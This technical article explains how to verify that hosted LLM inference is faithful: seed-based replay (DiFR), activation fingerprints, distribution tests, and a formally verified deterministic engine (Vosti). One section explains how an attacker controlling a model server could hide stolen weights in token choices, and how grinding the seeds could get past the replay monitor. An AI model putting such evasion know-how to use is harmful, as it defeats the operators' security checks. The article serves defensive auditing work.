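Because sampling is random, an honest host may answer the same prompt differently each time. Token-DiFR makes the outputs comparable by having the host and the verifier share a seed, the starting number from which a program generates its pseudo-random choices. If they also use the same sampling method, they draw the same random numbers, and almost every token should match.

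The vLLM engine picks tokens by the Gumbel-max method. Let ℓᵢ be the logit of token i and T the temperature. For every token in the vocabulary, the engine draws a random number gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It then chooses the token with the largest value of

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

Over many seeds, this method chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. With a fixed seed, the noise stays the same, so only a difference in the logits can change which token is chosen.

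The check has four steps:

1. The host generates an answer using a seed that the verifier also knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer into its reference model in a single forward pass, which produces the logits for every position.
3. It regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the token t̂ with the largest z at each position.
4. It measures how far the token t* that the host returned falls short of t̂:

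δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T × g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T × g[t*]).

The score δ is 0 when the two tokens agree. Here is an invented example with three tokens and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise from the seed | Sum | Score if the host returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.00 | −0.30 | 1.70 | 0.02 |
| dog | 1.50 | 0.22 | 1.72 | 0 |
| fox | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.62 |

The verifier expects "dog". If the host returned "cat", the score is only 0.02, which could come from rounding differences when the same numbers are added in a different order. Rounding is a much less likely explanation if the host returned "fox".

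Engines often restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. If the verifier's filter excludes the token that the host returned, the score is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap the scores, and they average them over many tokens because a single token is rarely conclusive. In their experiments, a suitable cap could cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

The verifier can check the output in a single forward pass because it already has all the host's tokens and can process them in parallel. The host has to generate them one after another, so verification typically has three to five times the throughput. One mismatch also doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, because the verifier always continues from the host's text rather than its own.

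### Matching the score to the sampler

Some engines, including Hugging Face's, use a different method called the inverse probability transform. The engine lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number u, and picks the token whose interval contains u. In the example, "cat" has a probability of 56.4%, "dog" 34.2% and "fox" 9.3%, so "cat" covers the line from 0 to 0.564, "dog" covers it from 0.564 to 0.907, and a draw of 0.57 gives "dog".

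The Gumbel score does not apply to this sampler, so Karvonen and colleagues define a separate score for it. They centre a narrow bell curve on u and calculate how much of it lies within the returned token's interval. When u is 0.57, "cat" is still plausible because its interval ends only 0.006 away, whereas the interval for "fox" starts more than 0.3 away.

Both samplers choose tokens with the same probabilities, but the same seed leads them to different tokens. A verifier that replayed an honest host's answers with the wrong sampler would therefore see about as much disagreement as if it had used the wrong seed. When Karvonen and colleagues deliberately used the wrong seed, 76–85% of tokens still matched, because the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token. So a match rate that seems fairly high can still mean that the verifier replayed the wrong random choices.

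Smaller details of the sampler can also matter. Ollama, a program for running models locally, skips the random draw when only one token survives the filter, so a verifier that makes the draw anyway will be one random number ahead for the rest of the answer. For speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, the host also has to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token at the end. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check for speculative decoding but have not tested it. They recommend that providers of open models agree on one sampler, such as vLLM's, which seems sensible because sampling takes little of the total computing time.

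### How many tokens a fault takes to show

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. For each model they compared nine configurations:

- The reference was vLLM on one NVIDIA H200 GPU with 16-bit numbers and a temperature of 1.
- Four honest variants used four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or Hugging Face's engine on one H200.
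- Four faulty variants used 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed.

Each configuration generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The paper describes this as about a million tokens per configuration, but its appendix lists counts from roughly 380,000 to 810,000.

The researchers report detection as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three models:

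| Fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The main result is that 300 tokens, about one answer of moderate length, are enough to detect 4-bit weights if any rate of false alarms is allowed. If the verifier may wrongly accuse no more than 1% of honest batches, the detection score is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 only at 1,000, so a customer who plans to confront a provider should collect at least 1,000 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens on the two smaller models.

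The numbers are this large because a faulty host still returns mostly the right tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that honest hosts match the verifier on over 98% of tokens, compared with 92–93% for hosts using 4-bit weights and 96–97% for hosts using an 8-bit KV cache. Each matching token is what a correct host would have produced, so all the evidence comes from the few tokens that differ and the size of their scores.

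The researchers also simulated a sampler bug similar to Anthropic's missing-token fault, but milder. For 1% of tokens, the sampler ignored the model's scores and picked at random from the top 2 candidates in one version and the top 32 in another. On Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR detected both versions with modest batches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average Token-DiFR score did not reveal the top-2 version, but counting only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier should therefore calculate several summaries of the same scores.

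### The honest implementation that looked faulty

The host's choice of honest set-up hardly mattered for the two smaller models, but it mattered much more for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table compares several hosts with a verifier running vLLM on one H200. The third column gives the score that only 1 token in 100 exceeded, and the last column gives the share of tokens that the verifier's filter would have excluded.

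| Host running Qwen3-30B-A3B | Matching tokens | 99th-percentile score | Excluded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 (same as verifier) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| vLLM, four H200s | 98% | 0.10 | 0.11% |
| vLLM, one A100 | 97% | 0.61 | 0.11% |
| Hugging Face, one H200 | 95% | 2.26 | 0.24% |
| vLLM, one H200, 8-bit KV cache | 96% | 0.52 | 0.40% |
| vLLM, one H200, 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 | 1.14% |

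Although the Hugging Face host used the right weights, the right precision and the same type of GPU as the verifier, it matched the reference less often than a host with an 8-bit KV cache. Karvonen and colleagues describe the two hosts' deviations as of the same order. On the 99th-percentile score, the Hugging Face host was even further from the reference than the host with 4-bit weights. They had made Hugging Face's engine copy vLLM's sampling procedure, so the sampler did not cause the difference, but they could not tell whether the cause was the mixture-of-experts design or details of the two engines.

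DiFR argues that a verifier who accepted this difference as noise would also have to accept an 8-bit KV cache, so it leaves the Hugging Face runs out of its main baseline for this model. The replay measures how much two implementations disagree, not which one is right, so someone who considers Hugging Face's engine correct could instead treat vLLM as the deviation.

Even without Hugging Face, a pooled baseline that accepted both A100 and H200 hosts made the smallest faults harder to detect. Token-DiFR's average score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1. When the verifier used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and engine as the host, it detected every fault within a few thousand tokens. Adding Hugging Face to the pool also made the 8-bit KV cache difficult to detect, although 4-bit weights and wrong seeds were still easy to detect.

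A verifier that accepts a wider range of honest set-ups is less sensitive to faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest host's average score is 1 if its set-up matches the verifier's, 4 on another type of GPU and 9 with another engine. A wrong temperature gives 3, an 8-bit KV cache 8 and 4-bit weights 20. A verifier that accepts only matching hosts can set its alarm threshold at 2 and catch all three faults. To accept the other GPU as well, it must raise the threshold above 4, and it then misses the wrong temperature. To accept the other engine, it must raise it above 9, and it then misses the 8-bit cache too. Collecting more tokens doesn't help, because the faulty hosts it misses are closer to the reference than some of the honest ones.

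A verifier therefore needs a baseline for each implementation and can't assume that one model's baseline suits another. Attestation can help, since the verifier could use the GPU's own report and a quote covering the engine build to choose the right reference. A host that misstated its GPU type would probably gain nothing, because a replay on the wrong GPU would raise its score.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a method that avoids testing every GPU and engine. The verifier keeps one reference implementation, measures how much a small deliberate fault, such as an 8-bit KV cache, changes its outputs, and accepts any host that deviates from the reference by less than that. However, the customer must then accept a provider that secretly uses an 8-bit cache.

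### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

When two tokens match, Token-DiFR learns nothing about how close the underlying calculations were. Activation-DiFR compares the calculations directly. As a model processes a token, it produces a list of internal numbers called activations, usually at least 4,096 of them in current models. Sending the whole list for every token would be expensive, so the host compresses it. If a is the list and P a random projection that both sides derive from a shared seed, the host sends the much shorter list

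f = P × a.

The verifier computes its own f in the same way and measures the distance between the two. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between the original lists is usually still visible after compression. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 2 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and about 16 to detect an 8-bit KV cache. The two sides do not need to share a sampling seed.

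*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that works on a similar principle. Once every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer and their positions. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects small ones more. To save space, the host encodes the positions and values together as a polynomial. For example, the value 3 at position 1 and the value 5 at position 2 both lie on the line y = 2x + 1, so the host needs to send only the coefficients 2 and 1. The verifier puts its own positions into the polynomial and compares the results with its own values. With 128 points, and whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding, the record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

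Ong and colleagues set fixed limits on how far the values may differ. Changing the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the attention kernel never exceeded those limits in their tests, and they report detecting every changed model, prompt and number precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that one set of limits for all models misses smaller deviations such as quantisation. For their comparison, they trained a separate detector on each method's scores. The table gives the bytes per token that each method needed to detect an 8-bit KV cache with an AUC of 0.999 and under 1% false alarms:

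| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, host and verifier on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, host and verifier on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, host on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Activation-DiFR needed less data in every case, though its inventors ran the comparison. The type of GPU mattered much more than the choice of method. Moving the host to an A100 raised the amount of data Activation-DiFR needed about 26-fold, so comparing activations reduces the problem of mismatched hardware but doesn't remove it.

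Unlike Token-DiFR, fingerprints show only that the text and the activations belong together, not that the model generated the text. A dishonest host could write any answer, run the correct model over it afterwards and send valid fingerprints. A provider that wants to save money gains nothing from this, because it still has to run the full model. But an attacker who wants to change the answers would willingly run it, so a customer worried about tampering should use Token-DiFR, with or without fingerprints.

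### Spot checks without a shared seed

Few customers can get their provider to cooperate on seeds and samplers. They don't need that cooperation at temperature zero, because the noise term disappears and the host should always return the token with the highest logit. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature zero to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. They compared the scores with those of their own 16-bit and quantised set-ups.

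Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit reference and the 8-bit KV cache, which fits what it advertised. SiliconFlow's was close to the score for 8-bit weights, which also fits what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation. A high score is therefore a reason to ask the provider what it runs, but is not by itself evidence of a worse model.

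A dishonest provider could defeat this check by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero. Most customers use higher temperatures, and checking those requests requires a known seed.

### Tests of the output distribution alone

An auditor who has neither the seed nor the weights can use the statistical test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The auditor collects one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted source, then tests whether both could come from the same distribution. The test compares only the text of the answers, as strings of characters or tokens, so it also works for closed models if the auditor can get genuine answers from the developer.

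*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial "shadow APIs". On mathematics and science questions, the answers that one service attributed to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from OpenAI's own. The paper warns that a pass does not certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues propose a different test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by how probable its tokens are. If both run the same model, every rank should come up equally often. If the service's answers keep ranking near one end, it is probably running something else. This test requires the weights, and it can't reliably distinguish an 8-bit version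 of the model from the original.

Replay with a shared seed is more demanding because it allows almost no choice of token. Karvonen and colleagues showed the difference by attacking a simpler statistic, the average improbability of the returned tokens. Quantising a model raises this average slightly, so they lowered the temperature (to 0.89 for 4-bit weights, for example) until the average was roughly normal again. The statistic then detected quantisation hardly better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked well. They didn't run this attack on the rank test, and Zhu and colleagues have not tested theirs against an adversary who knows how it works. But any test without a seed has to accept every answer the model might plausibly have given, which an attacker can exploit.

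### Replay when the host is compromised

One way to exploit it is to hide information in the answers. An attacker who controls a developer's model server and wants to steal the weights could have the server choose words that encode them piece by piece, while an accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers. This would attract less attention than copying a terabyte straight out of the data centre.

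In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker completely controls this server. In their design, a gateway between the server and its customers logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the model and code versions. A separate verification server replays a random sample of the log with trusted code, and the security team investigates large deviations. The attacker must either risk detection or send only tokens that the verifier would accept.

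This limits how much each token can carry. If A is the number of tokens that the verifier would accept at some position, the attacker's choice among them conveys at most

log₂ A bits.

The attacker cannot send any information at positions where only one token is acceptable. If two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions and only one at the rest, the attacker can send at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 bits if every token in the vocabulary were acceptable.

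In practice, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore classify a low-scoring token as suspicious if it is among the model's top few candidates (the top 8 in their main results) and as dangerous otherwise. With the top 8, a suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their scheme limited the attacker to under 0.5% of the information that unrestricted answers could carry, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take over 200 days instead of one. They acknowledge that the delay is useful mainly because it gives the security team time to respond and because the model loses value as it ages.

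The false-alarm rate is unclear because Rinberg and colleagues give it as under 1% in their abstract but under 0.01% in their list of contributions. For 500-token answers, a rate of 1% would mean about five false alarms per answer, while 0.01% would mean about one in every 20 answers.

The 0.5% figure also comes from 500 ordinary chat prompts run on the researchers' own servers. They concede that an attacker would look for prompts that leave more tokens acceptable. Busy commercial services are also noisier. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5% of positions, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own vLLM server. The bound is good evidence that replay can greatly slow this kind of theft, but an operator would have to measure the actual slowdown on its own hardware and traffic.

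### What the verification server has to assume

The bound depends on several conditions, which Rinberg and colleagues state openly:

- The verification server runs its code correctly and is not itself a route for stealing the weights.
- The log includes every message that leaves the server, and nobody can alter it.
- The attacker cannot predict or influence which answers the verification server will check.
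- The attacker cannot choose the random seeds.
- The attacker has no side channel, such as varying the time between tokens.

The seed condition matters because an attacker who could pick seeds might try about 1,000 of them until one produced an answer whose hash ended in the 10 bits they wanted to send. The replay would not detect this, because each answer would be valid. Rinberg and colleagues therefore advise against letting users set seeds. But a customer who wants to check a provider with Token-DiFR needs to know the seed, and Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set it. A trusted gateway could resolve this conflict by choosing each seed and revealing it to the customer after the answer. Rinberg and colleagues' most general bound still holds if the recipient knows the seed, but their two tighter bounds require it to stay secret.

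The verification server also needs protection from whoever broke into the host. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it in a TEE, isolating it from the network, or running code that predates the break-in. These precautions are more practical there because the verification server needs far less capacity than the main service. They mainly help a developer that distrusts its own servers. A customer who distrusts the developer would have to attest the verification server or replay the answers independently.

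The scheme doesn't address other ways of stealing a model, such as taking the hardware, copying a backup, abusing a developer's access or training an imitation on the model's answers. It also doesn't protect customers' prompts. An attacker who copies every prompt without changing the answers will pass every replay, so a good score is evidence that the host computed correctly, but not that it is uncompromised.

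Random sampling can miss rare tampering as well. If 1% of answers are malicious, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If an attacker changes only 1 answer in 10,000, for instance those on a single political topic, the chance falls to

1 − 0.9999⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 4.5%.

A customer with the weights and the seeds can do better by replaying the answers that matter most to them.

The verifier must also choose how closely its reference should resemble the host. An identical engine on an identical GPU gives the most sensitive check for tampering, but if that engine has a bug, the reference may reproduce it and produce the same wrong token. An independently written engine could expose the bug, but its ordinary numerical differences would hide small faults, as Hugging Face's did. An operator that can run both should use the matching reference for routine checks and the independent one when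 it adopts a new release.

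## Vosti: testing and proving one inference engine at a time

A verifier that runs the host's engine on the same type of GPU may still get different numbers, because the server's workload and cache can change the order of its arithmetic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) present an inference engine whose results do not depend on workload or cache. They proved this by machine, under stated assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. A verifier with a matching copy of such an engine would not need DiFR's tolerance for numerical noise, because any difference would be evidence of a fault or tampering.

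### What counts as deterministic

Inference is deterministic if, under a fixed configuration, two requests with the same prompt and sampler state get logits that agree bit for bit at every output position that both reach. This must hold even if one request reaches an idle server and the other a busy one with a full KV cache. The configuration covers the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a computed value. The sampler state consists of the sampler's settings and its point in the random sequence.

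Let view₁ and view₂ be the sequences of (logits, token) pairs that the two requests receive. The formal condition is that

view₁ is a prefix of view₂, or view₂ is a prefix of view₁.

If one run stops after three tokens and the other after five, their first three tokens must match. A server that never answers also meets this condition, since it never produces a conflicting output.

Ordinary engines already meet a weaker standard. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a typical server returns identical results if it receives exactly the same set of requests again. But each customer controls only one request in the set. The lab ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got the 80 different answers that Karvonen and colleagues mention. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as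 "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### Four ways to run the same request

An engine reads a prompt many tokens at a time, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decode. Qin and colleagues test four kinds of variation in how it does this:

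1. Batch composition: the number and length of the other requests in the batch can vary.
2. Prompt chunking: the engine may read a long prompt in several pieces, whose size depends on what else it has to do.
3. Prefill or decode: the same token can go through either stage. A host decodes its answer, for example, while a verifier that replays the answer reads it all at once.
4. Prefix reuse: the engine may take the keys and values for the start of a prompt from its cache, or compute them again.

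Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of how prefix reuse changes the arithmetic. Suppose an attention kernel handles keys in blocks of 32, with 80 keys in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes the two groups separately, it needs 3 + 2 = 5 blocks. If it processes all 128 keys together, it needs only 4 blocks, so it groups the sums differently.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of prefix reuse alone by sending requests one at a time at temperature zero. It used 80 tasks in which a model used tools over many steps. Without prefix reuse, repeated runs gave the same tokens and probabilities in all ten configurations tested. With it, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters diverged from the run without reuse in 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. A separate mathematics test found no detectable change in accuracy. The differences are still a problem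 for a verifier, because a request does not include the state of the server's cache, so the verifier can't tell which answer to expect.

### A pass on one model or backend

The engines vLLM and SGLang both have modes that aim to remove such variation, named "batch-invariant" in vLLM and "deterministic" in SGLang. Qin and colleagues tested both on one H200 GPU, using vLLM 0.28.0, SGLang 0.5.19 and 16-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They compared all the next-token logits and counted a match only if every bit agreed.

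The batch test ran 32 prompts alone and in groups of 2, 4 and 8. The chunking test ran 18 prompts with five chunk sizes and compared each run with an unchunked one, for 18 × 5 = 90 comparisons. The prefill and decode test generated 128 tokens after each of three prompts, then passed the same text to a separate engine, for 3 × 128 = 384 comparisons. The table gives the number of matches for some of the set-ups. FlashAttention 3 is a widely used set of attention kernels, and Triton is a language for writing kernels.

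| Engine and mode | Attention backend | Model | Batch (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill–decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | Llama | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | Llama | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | Gemma | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | Llama | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
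| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | Llama | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| Vosti | Triton | Llama and Gemma, each | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

On Llama, vLLM's batch-invariant mode with FlashAttention 3 passed every test. On Gemma, with the same engine, mode, backend and GPU, it failed 103 of the batch comparisons and all 90 chunking comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode dropped from 384 prefill–decode matches to 3 when only the attention backend changed. A verifier that used the Triton backend to replay an honest host's answers would therefore get different logits at almost every position.

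Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to their causes. Some layers of Gemma 3 attend only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the longest request in the batch to determine whether it has to mask tokens outside the window, which also changes how the kernel divides its work. One customer's long prompt can therefore alter the rounding in another customer's short one. Other mismatches arise because SGLang's Triton backend uses different algorithms for prefill and decode.

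The researchers caution that a mismatch shows numerical variation, which is not necessarily a bug for a mode's intended use. This is a fair defence of vLLM, because its *Batch Invariance* promises only that outputs do not depend on batch size or request order, and describes the feature as beta. It lists Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3 as validated, and it omits the test of decode against prefill for one model with windowed attention.

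SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* makes a broader claim, advertising "fully deterministic" inference and listing the Triton backend as compatible with both chunked prompts and prefix caching. The tests behind this claim count distinct outputs, which is a weaker check than comparing logits because small differences in logits often leave the chosen tokens unchanged. The launch post, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), reports 50 trials on one model, Qwen3-8B, with prefix caching off for two of the three backends.

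The type of GPU can matter too. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the blogger monishver11 describes a vLLM test in batch-invariant mode that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs and passed on other hardware. A customer who needs exact repeatability should therefore ask for test results on the model, backend and GPU that the service uses.

### A proof in two parts

Vosti may change when it computes something and where it stores the result, but it must keep the same sequence of floating-point operations for each token position. At startup it fixes the kernels and their tile sizes (how many rows and columns a kernel handles at once) to suit the model and hardware. If an operation has no approved configuration, Vosti does not run it.

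The proof treats the engine and the kernels separately. For a GPU operation K, let f_K(x) be the result for a single request with input x. The engine proof uses Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. Without specifying what K calculates, the engine proof assumes that each kernel returns f_K(x) for every request in a batch, and shows that the engine always supplies the right x, however it has scheduled the requests or arranged the cache.

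A separate verifier proves the assumption about the kernels. Each kernel has a contract that compares two runs. For matrix multiplication, one run has a batch of many rows and the other has a single row. If a row of the batch equals the single row and both runs use the same weights, the contract requires identical outputs for that row, whatever the other rows contain.

To prove this, the verifier pairs up the operations that produce the two outputs. It uses Z3, an SMT solver (a program that tests whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold), to check that the paired loops cover the same ranges and read equal inputs. For example, if each output is a sum of six products and the kernel always takes them two at a time, the order is the same in both runs and the proof succeeds. If the kernel took three at a time for large batches, the operations would no longer pair up, and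 the verifier would reject it.

Attention is harder because the kernel may process different numbers of tiles for the same token. For example, the 80th token can attend to 80 keys, which span ⌈80/32⌉ = 3 tiles of 32 keys each. If the kernel is also handling later tokens, it continues to a fourth tile, whose keys all come after the 80th token. Vosti's kernel keeps the 80th token's values unchanged during that step, and the verifier proves this. In vLLM's Triton kernel, processing such a tile can affect later rounding, which explains some of the mismatches on Gemma.

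### One cache reuse, step by step

The engine proof centres on an invariant, a condition that every step of the program must preserve. For each stored sequence of tokens t₀, t₁, … and each position p in it,

stored keys and values at p = those that a fresh run on t₀ … tₚ would compute.

Qin and colleagues illustrate it with cache pages that hold two tokens each. With invented words added, their example runs as follows:

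1. Request A is "Rome is very old" and request B is "Rome is quite large". They share page 7, which holds the values for "Rome is". A's ending is in page 2 and B's is in page 9.
2. Both requests finish, and the engine keeps the pages for later use. When memory runs short, it evicts page 2. It can't evict page 7, because page 9 continues from it.
3. Request C arrives with the same words as A. A hash leads the engine to page 7, and the engine then compares the exact tokens, their position and the preceding page, so two prefixes with the same hash cannot cause a mistake.
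4. The engine attaches page 7 to C. The values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the page holds exactly what a fresh run of C would compute.
5. The engine computes "very old" again in a new page that only C can write to. By the kernel contracts, these values also equal those of a fresh run, so the invariant still holds.

The invariant holds when the engine starts, because the cache is empty, and every step preserves it. The logits for a request therefore depend only on its own tokens.

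Such cache handling does go wrong in practice. In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 29 past cache bugs from vLLM and SGLang and found 8 new ones with a checking tool. In one SGLang bug, the engine freed a page that the prefix cache still pointed to. Another request then overwrote the page, and any later request with the original prefix read another customer's values. The engine didn't crash, so the only symptom was a changed answer. In Vosti, that write would break the invariant, and Verus would reject the code. The KVGuard tool catches a bug only if a test triggers it, but developers can use it on existing, widely used engines.

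### Proof effort and speed

Vosti's engine has 14,043 lines of code and 876 lines of specification. Its proof takes another 64,952 lines, more than four for each line of code. The kernels have 3,028 lines of code and 500 lines of contracts. They need no handwritten proof because the kernel verifier, which is 17,182 lines long, finds one automatically. Rechecking takes 53 seconds for the engine on a machine with 64 processor cores, and about 17 seconds for one configuration of the kernels.

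Qin and colleagues also ran the full set of 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and all 5,488 matched. These tests are useful even with a proof because they run the compiled code on a real GPU, while the proof only assumes that this code behaves as expected.

On one H200, Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it processed prompts more slowly than vLLM or SGLang. It finished simulated coding-agent sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. Those sessions suited Vosti because it spent over 90% of its time in them generating tokens. A service with long prompts and short answers would benefit less or not at all. Vosti was also slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes, so an operator would give up some speed for the proof.

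Other designs try to make deterministic inference faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps fast existing kernels but controls the shape of the computations, and reports 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch around a protected request. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lets the engine run normally, then checks its tokens in a computation of fixed shape and rolls back any that differ.

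A verifier may not need a special engine. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that a verifier can reproduce an ordinary engine's computation bit for bit, even on different NVIDIA hardware, if it has the right information about the original run. This would avoid slowing the host, but the host has to record and hand over details that a verifier could ignore with Vosti.

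### What the proof takes on trust

The guarantee depends on unverified components, including the Triton compiler, the GPU, and the program that translates kernels into a form Z3 can check. The engine proof also imports the kernel contracts in Verus's own language, and Verus does not recheck them, so a mistranslated contract could leave a gap between two proofs that are each correct. The attention proof assumes that certain values are finite, which Vosti does not check while it runs.

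Trusting the compiler is a substantial assumption. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied 301 bugs in eight frameworks that generate kernels, including Triton. Many produced wrong results without an error message, often only for particular input sizes, such as those that do not divide evenly into tiles. A compiler bug would make Vosti nondeterministic if its effect depended on the batch size, as it did with the compiler bug in Anthropic's TPU software, but not if it always gave the same wrong number.

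### Deterministic engines that compute the wrong thing

Vosti's proof does not establish that the outputs are those of the intended model. Qin and colleagues note that an engine returning all-zero logits for every request would be deterministic. A bug in the attention formula would likewise produce the same wrong answer every time.

*Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether kernels compute the right function. The tool runs a kernel and a trusted reference on symbols instead of numbers, so that each output becomes an algebraic expression, and then tests whether the two expressions are equal. It found 82 bugs in 2,408 production kernels, 76 of them previously unknown. One kernel added a small constant instead of subtracting it. For typical inputs, the error was smaller than the rounding tolerance in ordinary tests, so those tests could not detect it.

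Vosti's kernel verifier and Racer would catch different faults. Racer treats (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) as equal, so it would accept two kernels that round differently. Vosti's verifier would reject that difference, but it could accept another faulty kernel that Vu and Tan found, which used the first attention head's data for every head. An operator who wants repeatable and correct kernels should use both kinds of check.

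The proof also does not show that a host runs Vosti. An operator could point customers to the published proof and serve them with another engine. Customers would need a quote containing a measurement of the engine binary, and evidence that the binary was built from the verified source code. Even then, an attacker could change the weights in memory, and the altered answers would repeat exactly. Replaying an answer on a trusted copy of Vosti would expose the change if it affected that answer's logits and the host returned those logits with the text.

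### What a change requires

The guarantee holds for one model and one deployment configuration. It does not ensure identical results across number formats, kernel settings, compiler versions or GPU types, so changing any of these requires some new work.

| Change | What developers have to prove or test again |
|---|---|
| Another size of a supported model | Kernel checks for the new dimensions and tile sizes, and the comparison tests |
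| A new kernel | Its contract, and bitwise agreement with the old kernel if the engine will switch between them |
| Another GPU, number format or compiler version | Kernel checks for any changed settings, and tests of the compiled code |
| A mixture-of-experts model | That routing does not depend on other requests, and that each token's result returns to the right request |
| A model with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens | A new cache invariant for the summary, and agreement between prefill and decode |
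| Several GPUs | The order of sums across GPUs, and the handling of requests and cache entries between them |

A computer can do most of the work in the first three rows, but the others need new proofs. So far, Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out Kimi K2 and gpt-oss. vLLM's list of validated models includes gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3, so its tested mode covers many more of the models that customers use than Vosti's proof does. For models Vosti doesn't cover, customers still have to rely on replay and on tests of the particular serving stack.

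## VeriAttn, sampled proofs and Hollow-LLM: checking a computation on an untrusted GPU

Replaying an answer, as DiFR does, requires a trusted machine that can run the whole model. If a client could check the host's arithmetic without repeating it, it could accept answers even from a compromised host. Such a check would not keep prompts private, because a host that computes on unencrypted prompts can still read and copy them.

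### Freivalds' test

Most of a transformer's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a GPU returns C as the product of A and B. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a way to check this without redoing the multiplication. The verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

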